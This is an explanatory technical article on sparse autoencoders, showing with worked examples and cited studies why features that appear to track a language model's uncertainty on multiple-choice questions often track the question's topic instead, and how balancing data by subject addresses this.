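# Sparse autoencoder features that track a question's topic, not the model's uncertainty

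## What sparse autoencoders extract from a model answering questions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to describe the internal state of a language model. The language model represents text as long lists of numbers that mean little to a human reader. The SAE has many thousands of units, called features, and describes each list using the few that are active. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a famous bridge or a security hole in code.

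One use of SAEs is to look for signs that a model is unsure of an answer. Because models make more mistakes on some subjects than on others, a feature that only tracks a subject, such as statistics, may look like a sign of uncertainty. A topic feature's activation depends on the subject of the text and does not vary with the model's uncertainty among questions on the same subject. An uncertainty feature's activation does vary with the model's uncertainty among such questions, and this holds across subjects.

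### Activations and the autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the main vector is the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds its result to. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, this vector has 4,096 entries.

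Inspecting a model neuron by neuron does not get far, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The likely reason, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so stores each concept as a combination of them. Such a combination is a direction in the space of activations. An SAE is an attempt to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a residual-stream vector *x* into a much longer vector of feature activations:

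$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and the matrix and the bias *b* are numbers fixed in training. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the few entries that remain:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has one column of the decoder matrix, which is the feature's direction. The rebuilt vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

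$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and *S* is the sparsity penalty. Early SAEs used the sum of the activations as the penalty, while Gemma Scope uses the number of non-zero activations. Raising λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Without pressure towards sparsity, an SAE could reconstruct its input well without separating it into distinct features.

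Three versions of σ are common. ReLU sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty for further sparsity. TopK keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no separate penalty. JumpReLU sets every value below a positive threshold to zero, and training adjusts the threshold for each feature. The choice affects how to interpret a zero, since a feature in a TopK SAE can be inactive merely because other features were stronger on that token. To avoid this, He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, convert their TopK SAEs to a fixed threshold after training.

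The training loss has no term for meaning, so researchers must work out afterwards what each feature responds to, usually with the help of a label written by another language model. Many features track subject matter. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Features were generally less specific at low activations, so a weak activation is poor evidence that the named concept is present. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

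The reconstruction is also incomplete. For the Claude SAEs, it explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some of what the model computes about a question may be in the unexplained part, which no search over features will find.

### Public sets of autoencoders

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of computation. Lieberum and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. Most studies of uncertainty therefore use SAEs published by others. Google followed its original release with a set for the newer Gemma 3 models, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). A group around Fudan University published Llama Scope, and the Qwen Team published *Qwen-Scope* (2026) for Alibaba's Qwen models. The table gives the number of features in each residual-stream SAE.

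| Set | Models | Features per layer, all layers | Other sizes, some layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 and 65,536 | up to about 1 million |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 and 131,072 | up to about 1 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | 16,384 and 262,144 | 65,536 and about 1 million |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 and 131,072 | none |
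| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32K to 128K, depending on the model | none |

Most sets also come in several degrees of sparsity. For Gemma Scope 2, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives target ranges of roughly 10 to 20 active features per token in the sparsest version and 60 to 150 in the densest. A feature belongs to one SAE, at one layer, size and sparsity, and a different SAE on the same model may divide the same information differently. A finding about "the uncertainty features of Llama" therefore depends on the SAE set used as well as on Llama.

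The features an SAE extracts also depend on the text it was trained on. Google trained the original Gemma Scope SAEs almost entirely on text like the model's own training data, of which exam questions are presumably a small part. For Gemma Scope 2, Google also adapted versions of the SAEs to chat data.

### One question, from prompt to features

*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. An invented example in this format is "Which city is the capital of Australia?", with the options A, Sydney; B, Canberra; C, Melbourne; and D, Perth. The prompt ends with "Answer:".

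The model turns this text into a few dozen tokens and gives each a vector. As the vectors pass through the layers, the attention mechanism copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. By the middle of the network, the vector at the colon can hold information about the question, the options, the format, and which letter is likely to come next. The researcher takes this vector from one layer, say the sixteenth, and runs it through that layer's SAE encoder. For Llama-3.1-8B with the smaller Llama Scope SAE, the encoder turns the vector's 4,096 numbers into 32,768 feature activations, nearly all of them zero.

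The model's last layer produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The researcher keeps the logits of the four answer letters and converts them into probabilities that add up to one. The record for this question contains the feature activations, the four probabilities, the letter with the highest probability, and whether that letter is correct. Patel and colleagues built such records for about 7,000 questions and searched them for features whose activations differ between groups of answers.

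Features are read here at the colon, the final prompt token. The usual alternative is to take each feature's maximum activation over all tokens of the text. Suppose a feature for Australian places has an activation of 6 on "Australia", 4 on "Sydney" and 0 on the colon. Its value is 0 at the final token and 6 by the maximum. The maximum therefore includes everything the text mentions, even the wrong options. A feature that is active only at the colon has the same value either way. Reading at the final token has another advantage when every prompt ends in the same way, because the token is constant and differences in its features must come from the text before it.

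Evidence is mixed on whether it works better to read SAE features at the last token or to pool them across tokens, and the answer depends on the task. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained simple classifiers on SAE features of GPT-4o to detect violent content, harassment, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Taking the maximum across tokens improved the SAE classifiers substantially overall, but the last token did better for sentiment, perhaps because the model had already gathered the relevant information there. Their test for false answers used the question together with a finished answer, so its last token came after the answer. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a study of feature labels across languages and rewordings, compared the last token with the average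 over tokens. Both methods ranked the conditions in the same order, but only the last token separated them cleanly from their baselines.

The final prompt token is the more natural place to look for uncertainty, since the model has processed the whole question by then but has not yet answered. Features read there can still reflect the question's topic, because attention can carry the information that a question is about Australia to that token, a colon, as easily as any other information.

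### Answer entropy

The four probabilities give a direct measure of the model's uncertainty. Answer entropy is their spread:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when all the probability lies on one option, and reaches its maximum, ln 4 or about 1.39, when all four options are equally likely. Suppose the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.94 and each of the other three cities 0.02. Sydney contributes 0.058 and the others 0.078 each, so the entropy is about 0.29. Now suppose the model is asked what year the Suez Canal opened, and gives 0.40 to 1869, 0.30 to 1859, 0.20 to 1879 and 0.10 to 1889. The contributions are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, so the entropy is about 1.28, close to the maximum.

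Patel and colleagues report a mean entropy of 0.824 for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, which lies between these two cases if they used the natural logarithm. The measure covers only the four letters and discards any probability the model assigned to starting its reply with another word. Open-ended answers have no fixed list of options, so researchers usually sample several answers and measure how much they differ.

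### Uncertainty, correctness, difficulty and expressed doubt

In the invented examples, the model confidently answers Sydney when the capital is Canberra, and it is unsure about the canal even though its top choice, 1869, is correct. Entropy doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, because it depends only on the model's probabilities and correctness also depends on the facts. Swapping the probabilities of Sydney and Canberra would correct the answer but leave the entropy at 0.29.

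A question's difficulty is also different from the model's uncertainty about it. Researchers can estimate difficulty without examining the model, by measuring the share of people or other models that get the question wrong. A model whose training text included an obscure statute may easily answer a question about it that nearly everyone else gets wrong. Difficulty and uncertainty still tend to occur together, which makes them hard to separate. Patel and colleagues warn that the features they class as "pure uncertainty" may still encode difficulty or domain, because their test compares confident with uncertain answers without holding difficulty or domain constant.

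A feature may respond to expressions of doubt, such as "perhaps", "it is unclear" or "I am not sure", in a weather forecast or a court judgment, regardless of how sure the model is of its own next token. A model can also answer without hedging when its probabilities are almost even. Patel and colleagues offered Llama-3.1-8B a fifth option, "I don't know", on 7,021 held-out questions. The model chose it 619 times, and its accuracy on the remaining questions was 63.67%, compared with 61.91% when it had to answer every question. It still gave about 2,300 wrong answers without expressing doubt, so a feature that follows the words "I don't know" would miss most of the errors.

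### AUROC

Researchers commonly use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a score separates two kinds of cases. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank negative cases above positive ones.

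Suppose wrong answers are the positive cases and entropy is the score. Two wrong answers have entropies of 1.1 and 0.3, and three right answers have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, which makes six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 1.1 ranks above all three right ones, which counts for 3. The wrong answer at 0.3 ranks above one, ties with one and ranks below one, which counts for 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. The AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

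On MMLU, Patel and colleagues find that answer entropy predicts whether Llama-3.1-8B's answers are correct with an AUROC of 0.805, so uncertainty and correctness are closely related there but far from identical. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, reports a similar AUROC of 0.808 for the probability of Gemma-2-2B's top token on 400 short factual questions. The two figures are not comparable because he selected 200 questions on which the model's sampled answers varied a lot and 200 on which they varied less. Leaving out the questions in between probably makes correct and incorrect answers easier to separate.

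A feature's activation can serve as the score in the same way. Since most features are zero on most questions, ties are very common and pull the AUROC towards 0.5. A feature that is active on 5% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones has an AUROC of only 0.525, even though the model is wrong every time the feature is active.

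## Why a search for uncertainty finds topic features

A typical search for uncertainty features compares questions that a model gets wrong, or answers with high entropy, with questions it gets right, and ranks features by how well their activations separate the two groups. Topic features can rank near the top for two reasons. SAE training favours features for subject matter, so many of the candidates are topic features. Hard subjects are also overrepresented among the questions the model gets wrong, so features that respond to those subjects are active more often in that group.

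### What reconstruction favours

A feature lowers the training loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty. Suppose the penalty is λ = 4 for each active feature. If a residual-stream vector has a component of size *c* along a feature's direction, and no other feature covers it, activating the feature reduces the squared error by *c*². On a token where the subject of the text contributes a component of 6, a feature for that subject lowers the loss by 36 − 4 = 32. A feature for an uncertainty signal with a component of 1.5 would reduce the error by only 2.25 and add 4 to the penalty, raising the loss by 1.75. The total effect on the loss also depends on how many tokens the feature is active on.

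Subject matter probably affects a model's activations both often and strongly. A textbook chapter on statistics stays on statistics for thousands of tokens, and the subject affects which words are likely to come next on most of them. Uncertainty between four answer letters matters on only a handful of tokens, in a format that is rare in ordinary text. This argument is based on reasoning about text, not on a measurement of how much of the variation in activations is due to topic. A general signal of uncertainty could also be as common as any subject, because a language model is more or less unsure of the next token at every position. The argument is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that an autoencoder would learn a separate feature for an uncertainty signal that is small, or that appears only when the model is about to answer a question.

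Topic features are easy to find. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), a study of interpretability for finance, gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which activates features for the French flag, the Eiffel Tower and wine. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) collected biology features from Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features. They ran textbooks on biology, world history and geology through the model and shortlisted features that were well supported in the biology text, more active there than in the other two, or concentrated in particular chapters. Many of the active features followed punctuation, formatting or general patterns of discourse, so topic features are only part of what an SAE extracts.

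### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

Girrbach and Akata (2026) make a more formal case in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*. A topic model is a statistical description of a collection of documents in which each document mixes several themes. In the best-known version, latent Dirichlet allocation, a document might be 70% sport and 30% finance. The model generates each word by drawing a theme in those proportions and then drawing a word from that theme's vocabulary. Fitting the model means inferring the themes from the words.

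Girrbach and Akata replace the words with vectors. They start from a document embedding *D*, a single vector that represents a whole text, and assume that it is a sum of many small contributions. Each contribution points along the direction of one topic. In the limit of very many, very small contributions, the sum simplifies to:

$$D = s\,W\theta + \varepsilon$$

The columns of *W* are the topic directions, θ holds the document's topic proportions, *s* is the total strength of all topics together, and ε is random noise with variance σ². Writing *a* = *s*θ for the strength of each topic, the most probable explanation of *D* is the one that minimises:

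$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D - Wa\|^2 + \beta\,\|a\|_1, \qquad a \ge 0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the topic strengths, and follows from the assumption that large total strengths are exponentially less likely than small ones. Multiplying the whole expression by 2σ² gives the loss of an early SAE, where *a* is the feature activations, *W* is the decoder and λ = 2σ²β. Training such an SAE therefore amounts to fitting a topic model to the vectors. A similar derivation covers TopK SAEs, with a fixed limit on the number of topics instead of the penalty.

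The result assumes that there are many small contributions, that each points exactly along its topic's direction, and that the strengths of different topics are independent. Independence is doubtful for exam questions, since statistics and algebra tend to appear together. One step of the derivation is also loose. The simplified equation for *D* is a good approximation when κ, which sets the shape of the distribution of *s*, is large, but the plain sum-of-activations penalty follows only when κ is 1.

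A "topic" in this derivation is any direction that documents share to different degrees. It does not have to be a subject such as statistics, so a direction for hesitant prose would qualify. Girrbach and Akata point out that embeddings also carry sentiment, document length and style, and that an SAE may pick these up alongside themes.

The link to subject matter therefore rests on their experiments. They trained SAEs with 3,072 features on embeddings of news posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, newspaper articles and tweets. They then estimated which words went with each feature and merged similar features into between 50 and 500 topics. To test coherence, they had a language model rate from 0 to 100 how well each topic's top 20 words belonged together. With 50 topics, the SAE topics averaged 77.25, and the best of eight earlier topic models averaged 70.24. With 500 topics, the scores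 were 71.22 and 59.61. The language model was also given six words, five from one topic and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 54.31% of the time with the 50 SAE topics and 44.61% with the best alternative, while guessing would succeed a sixth of the time.

These results show that SAE features can be grouped into readable subjects when the input is one vector per document, which mostly summarises what the document is about. The experiments do not cover the residual stream at the final prompt token, which holds more than this kind of summary. The results give reason to expect topic features from SAE training, but they do not establish what share of a language model's features are topic features.

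### Hard subjects and wrong answers

A topic feature correlates with error only if the model's accuracy differs between topics. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) provide evidence of such differences in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It answered 83.28% of 4,126 held-out MMLU questions correctly. They sorted the questions by embedding similarity into 39 overlapping topic groups. To get a confidence score, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False".

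They then replaced each score with the average accuracy of all answers with a similar score. After this correction, confidence should match accuracy over the whole benchmark, but it can still differ from accuracy within a single topic. Such a gap means that answers with the same original score were right more often in one topic than in another. Fedorova and colleagues measured the gap as the squared difference between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the answers in a topic. Its mean over the 39 topics was 0.011. In the worst topic it was 0.061, a typical gap of about 25 percentage points.

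Chance accounts for some of this, because an average topic contained only about 160 held-out questions. The Brier score gives firmer evidence. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of a correct answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if wrong, so lower is better. Fedorova and colleagues compared corrections fitted with different information and scored them on new questions. They also tried MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and TriviaQA and PopQA, which ask for short factual answers.

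| Information used to correct the confidence score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Score and topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Score and properties of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Score, topic and properties of the reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Knowing the topic improved the predictions on all four benchmarks. The other predictors were properties of the reasoning, taken from ten yes-or-no questions about the written text, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or weighed several plausible answers. On MMLU, these properties helped more than the topic, and adding the topic to them lowered the Brier score by only 0.001. On PopQA, the topic helped more. How much a topic feature looks like an uncertainty feature will therefore depend on the benchmark.

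Topic does not account for all the differences in accuracy. Among computer-security answers with a topic-corrected confidence of 70–80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so the correction appeared to work. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, and 90.6% for the remaining 53 answers. The samples are small, but they suggest that reliability varies within a subject, which an uncertainty feature could track and a topic feature could not.

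Researchers searching for error features may also be comparing subjects if the model is more accurate on some than on others. If the wrong answers in a data set are mostly about statistics and the right ones mostly about geography, a researcher who compares wrong with right answers is also comparing statistics with geography. Winnicki and colleagues deliberately compared biology with history and geology to find biology features.

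### A worked example with two subjects

Suppose a data set has 500 geography questions and 500 statistics questions, and the model correctly answers 90% of the geography questions and 50% of the statistics questions. One feature is active at the same strength on every statistics question and inactive on every geography question.

| | Statistics (feature active) | Geography (feature inactive) | Total |
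|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Right answers | 250 | 450 | 700 |

To find the feature's AUROC for error, pair each of the 300 wrong answers with each of the 700 right ones, which makes 210,000 pairs. In 250 × 450 = 112,500 pairs, the feature is active on the wrong answer only. In 50 × 250 = 12,500 pairs, it is active on the right answer only. The other 85,000 pairs are ties and count as half:

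$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{112{,}500 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 85{,}000}{210{,}000} \approx 0.738$$

The feature is active on every statistics question, so every pair of a wrong and a right answer within statistics is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. It is inactive on every geography question, so the AUROC within geography is also 0.5. All of the feature's apparent skill comes from pairs that compare a statistics question with a geography question.

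A test of statistical significance can't show whether the feature tracks uncertainty or topic. The feature does correlate with error, at 0.44, which is almost 14 standard errors from zero with 1,000 questions, but it is wrong to interpret that correlation as uncertainty. Using entropy instead of error would not help if the model is also less sure of its answers to statistics questions, which is likely given its 50% accuracy on them.

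The topic feature can even rank above a real uncertainty feature. Suppose a second feature is active on 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, in geography and statistics alike. For a feature that is either on or off, the AUROC has a simple form:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + (\text{share of wrong answers active}) - (\text{share of right answers active})}{2}$$

This gives (1 + 0.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.7 for the second feature, both overall and within each subject. Ranking by overall AUROC puts the statistics feature first, although only the second feature carries any information about which statistics answers are wrong.

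A topic feature may still help predict errors. A system that flagged every statistics answer for review would catch 250 of the 300 errors. But the prediction works only while the mix of questions and the model's accuracy on them stay the same. If the geography questions were about obscure villages and the statistics questions were elementary, so that the two accuracies swapped, the same feature would have an AUROC of 0.262.

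Real data sets are less clear-cut than this. A model's accuracy varies gradually across MMLU's many subjects, and a feature may cover part of a subject or several related ones. Still, in an SAE with tens of thousands of features, there are many chances for one to match the subjects on which a model is less accurate. It is unclear how many of the features that researchers have described as uncertainty features are of this kind, since none of the studies cited in this section counts them.

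### A confidence signal spread over many features

Topic features may rank highest in a search because no single feature strongly tracks uncertainty. The model's confidence could be spread across many features, each only weakly related to it.

The evidence comes from *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, the researchers studied GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, using a public SAE for its sixth layer. They gave the model each question from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, together with a correct or an incorrect answer. They then tested which features' activations correlated with whether the answer was correct.

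Of the SAE's 24,576 features, 307 had a significant correlation after adjusting for the number of tests. The largest was 0.238 in absolute value. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so no single feature explained as much as 6%. Linear probes, which predict correctness from a weighted sum of all the entries in the residual-stream vector, explained more than 35%. In the invented data above, the statistics feature had a correlation of 0.44, nearly twice the largest that Cho and colleagues found. The settings differ, but the comparison shows how easily a topic feature could rank first when each feature carries so little of the signal of interest.

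Across 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, Cho and colleagues projected the residual stream onto a few directions chosen to follow correctness. Prediction was best with two to eight directions and got worse with more. A signal can fit into a few directions and still be spread over many features. Suppose 100 features vary independently, each with a variance of one, and the signal is 0.1 times the sum of their activations. A probe that adds them up recovers the signal exactly, but each feature's correlation with it is only 0.1, so each explains 1% of the signal's variance.

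However, the comparison between features and probes is uneven. The SAE was at the sixth layer, while the best probe for GPT-2 small was at the last, and probes did less well halfway through the model (AUROC 0.704, compared with 0.772 at the end). The comparison is also between a single feature and a probe that sums over a whole vector. A probe trained on all the SAE features would show whether the SAE had lost the information or only divided it among them.

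The labels record whether an answer supplied to the model was correct, not how sure the model was. Cho and colleagues use "confidence" to mean the model's internal representation of correctness. On TruthfulQA, the entropy of GPT-2 small's next-token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance. So the finding that correctness is spread over many features doesn't show that answer entropy is too.

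The features most associated with correct answers responded to named entities, numbers and specific facts, while those most associated with incorrect answers responded to hedging, expressions of uncertainty and abstract concepts. TruthfulQA supplies correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, so differences in wording can explain this pattern more easily than differences in subject. Holding the subject constant removes topic features from the ranking, but it may leave features for other kinds of content.

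A probe that combines many directions has the same problem, because it can give weight to topic directions whenever they help it predict its training labels. Probes that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA alone had average AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model.

### Crowding under a TopK limit

In a TopK SAE, only the *K* strongest features stay active, so a weak uncertainty feature's activation also depends on how many topic features score higher. Suppose *K* is 3 and an uncertainty feature scores 4 on two questions. On the first, features for statistics, exam questions and percentages score 9, 7 and 5, so the uncertainty feature ranks fourth and its activation is set to zero. On the second, only the features for geography and exam questions score higher, at 8 and 7, so the uncertainty feature keeps its activation of 4.

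Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, show that features near the cutoff drop out in this way. They trained TopK SAEs of several sizes, with several values of *K*, on the eighth layer of GPT-2, and measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. Features with scores closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. One feature that ranked 128th, the last active place, fell to 155th when the sentence was paraphrased.

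Allowing more active features made the problem worse. Rare features, meaning those active on roughly 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active after a paraphrase 64.5% of the time when *K* was 32, 59.1% when it was 64, and 49.7% when it was 128. The total number of features in the SAE made little difference. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to crowding around the cutoff. The last feature included and the first one excluded had almost equal scores on 10% of inputs when *K* was 32, and on 54% when it was 128. Raising *K* in an existing SAE could only let more features through, but these SAEs were trained separately. Training with a larger *K* probably produces more features that are only weakly active, and these are easily lost. Some may also drop out because their score falls to zero or below, without another feature taking their place.

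Huang and colleagues did not test uncertainty features, and they measured survival on vectors averaged over a text's tokens, not on a single final token. The size of the effect also varies between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare features survived 98.7% of the time in a smaller SAE with *K* at 32 and 92.9% in a larger one with *K* at 128.

Crowding of this kind cannot happen when a researcher reads features from Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, two of the most widely used public sets. Both apply thresholds, so a feature's activation does not depend on how it ranks against others, though a weak feature can still fall below its threshold. With an SAE that does apply TopK, a researcher can compare the feature's score before and after the cutoff to tell whether a zero means that the signal was absent or only that other features scored higher.

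## Choosing the questions and the measure of uncertainty

Before looking at any features, a researcher has to choose a measure of uncertainty, a set of questions, and a token at which to read the activations. These choices largely determine whether comparing uncertain answers with confident ones also means comparing different topics.

### Measures of uncertainty

For multiple-choice questions, the simplest measure is answer entropy, which is computed from the model's probabilities for the answer letters and needs only one run of the model. Patel and colleagues chose this format because each answer is clearly right or wrong and the uncertainty can be computed directly from those probabilities. They consider open-ended answers harder to compare between models, partly because models split text into tokens differently. A drawback of multiple choice is that three absurd wrong options can produce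 a low entropy even if the model could not have answered without seeing the options.

Entropy also predicts errors better in some subjects than in others. In *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) tested Phi-4, Mistral and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions from 14 topics. Entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 in biology but 0.55, close to chance, in mathematics. They conclude that entropy predicts errors on questions that depend on knowledge but not on those that depend on reasoning. Even a feature that tracked entropy perfectly would therefore do poorly at identifying wrong mathematics answers.

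For open-ended questions, researchers usually sample several answers and compute their entropy. Suppose a model answers "Who is the author of Frankenstein?" 20 times, with "Mary Shelley" eight times, "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" six times, "It was Shelley" four times and "Bram Stoker" twice. If every wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.28, as high as for the invented question about the Suez Canal. If only the first word counts, the model answers "Mary" 14 times, "It" four times and "Bram" twice, and the entropy is 0.80.

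Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy. The shares are then 0.9 for Shelley and 0.1 for Stoker, and the entropy is 0.33. This is closer to what the researcher wants to know, but it requires judging which answers mean the same thing, which another language model usually does. If that model makes more mistakes in subjects where things have many names, the measure itself will vary with topic.

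*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) asks the model each question in five wordings and computes the entropy of the answers. This detects cases where the answer depends on the phrasing, which repeated sampling from one prompt would miss. However, with only five answers, the entropy is a coarse measure.

Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. Patel and colleagues cite work by Kadavath and colleagues in which models gave well-calibrated estimates of their own correctness. Sychev and colleagues tested a related method, in which a language model acts as a judge, and found that its estimates predicted errors about as well as random guessing. Using stated confidence to search for features is also risky, because a feature that correlates with it may only track expressions of doubt.

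Researchers need to record when the model declines to answer, whichever measure they use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the entropy of the first answer token with a probe on the model's internal activations. Entropy separated uncertain from confident errors better, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. But in a comparison that included abstentions, entropy performed close to or below chance for the Llama and Gemma models, probably because a model can be almost certain of the first word of "I don't know" even though it has no answer, which makes the entropy low.

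### Data sets and tokens

The quickest way to get confident and uncertain answers is to take an easy data set and a hard one. Suppose the easy set contains short school science questions and the hard set contains long questions about professional law. If a feature for legal language is active on every law question and no science question, it separates the two sets with an AUROC of 1, and a feature for long passages can do the same. An uncertainty feature with an AUROC of 0.7, like the one in the earlier worked example, would rank below both. Collecting more questions from the same two sets would not help, because every hard question would still be long and about law.

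Drawing all the questions from one subject removes most of this problem, but it doesn't show whether a feature tracks uncertainty in general or only in that subject. A benchmark that covers many subjects in one format is usually better, as long as the confident and uncertain groups contain the same mix of subjects.

The choice of token also matters. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses activations from the last token of the answer, which suits a detector that checks finished answers. But those activations also reflect the words of the answer, so the final prompt token is still better for studying uncertainty before the model answers.

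### Drawing equal numbers from each subject

A simple model shows why the mix of subjects matters. Suppose a feature's average activation on a question is *a*ₛ + *bu*, where *a*ₛ depends on the subject *s*, *u* is the model's uncertainty, and *b* is the effect of uncertainty on the feature. Let *h*ₛ and *l*ₛ be the shares of the high-entropy and low-entropy groups that come from subject *s*. The difference between the feature's average activations in the two groups is then:

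$$\bar f_{\text{high}} - \bar f_{\text{low}} = \sum_s (h_s - l_s)\,a_s + b\,(\bar u_{\text{high}} - \bar u_{\text{low}})$$

The sum is the contribution of topic. It is zero for every feature if each subject makes up the same share of both groups. For a topic feature, *b* is also zero, so there is no difference between the groups on average.

To include equal numbers of high-entropy and low-entropy questions in each subject, the researcher counts both groups and randomly draws as many questions from each as the smaller group contains. In the invented example below, geography has only 60 high-entropy questions and statistics has only 80 low-entropy ones.

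| Group | Geography | Statistics | Share from statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high-entropy questions | 60 | 240 | 80% |
| All low-entropy questions | 300 | 80 | 21% |
| High-entropy, balanced | 60 | 80 | 57% |
| Low-entropy, balanced | 60 | 80 | 57% |

A feature with an activation of 5 on every statistics question and 0 on every geography question averages 4.0 in the full high-entropy group and 1.05 in the full low-entropy group. It averages 2.86 in both balanced groups. Balancing the groups leaves only 280 of the 680 questions.

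The entropy threshold can be the same for all subjects or set separately for each. A single threshold gives "high entropy" the same meaning in every subject, but a subject with hardly any high-entropy questions has to be excluded. Separate thresholds, such as the top and bottom quarter within each subject, keep every subject, but a "high-entropy" geography question may then have lower entropy than a "low-entropy" statistics question.

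Balancing by subject also doesn't remove topic differences within a subject. If the uncertain geography questions are mostly about plate tectonics and the confident ones about capitals, a feature for plate tectonics will still be more active on the uncertain questions. Question length and format can also differ between the groups, and a researcher can balance them in the same way if there are enough questions.

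### The *Feature Rivalry* study

To avoid comparing data sets, Harshavardhan drew both groups of questions in *Feature Rivalry* from PopQA, a collection of about 14,000 short factual questions. He used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs. He hypothesized that an uncertain model activates several competing concepts, which suppress one another. If so, pairs of features with strongly negative correlations across questions, which he calls rivals, should be more common when the model is uncertain.

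He sampled 20 answers to each of 2,000 questions and computed the entropy of the answers' first words for each question. He divided this by ln 20, so scores range from 0, when all the first words are the same, to 1, when all 20 differ. He took 200 questions with scores above 0.7 as the ambiguous group and 200 with scores below 0.5 as the unambiguous group. At every second layer from 0 to 24, he calculated the correlations between all pairs of up to 300 features at the last token. His rivalry score for a layer is the 5th percentile of these correlations, so a more negative score means stronger rivalry.

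The distributions of correlations differed significantly between the groups at layer 0 (p = 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶) and layer 12 (p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵). These p-values overstate the evidence because the correlations are far from independent. The 300 features make 44,850 pairs, but each feature belongs to 299 of them, and all the correlations come from the same 200 questions. The test also compares the whole distributions, while the rivalry score concerns only the most negative correlations. The gap in the rivalry score was largest at layer 10, where the distributions did not differ significantly.

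Harshavardhan used layer 10 for his other two experiments. In one, he pushed the model's activations along the difference between two rival features. At the lowest strength, this changed 20% of outputs on average, compared with 14% for a random direction. He counted any change in the output, so the result does not show that the features represent uncertainty.

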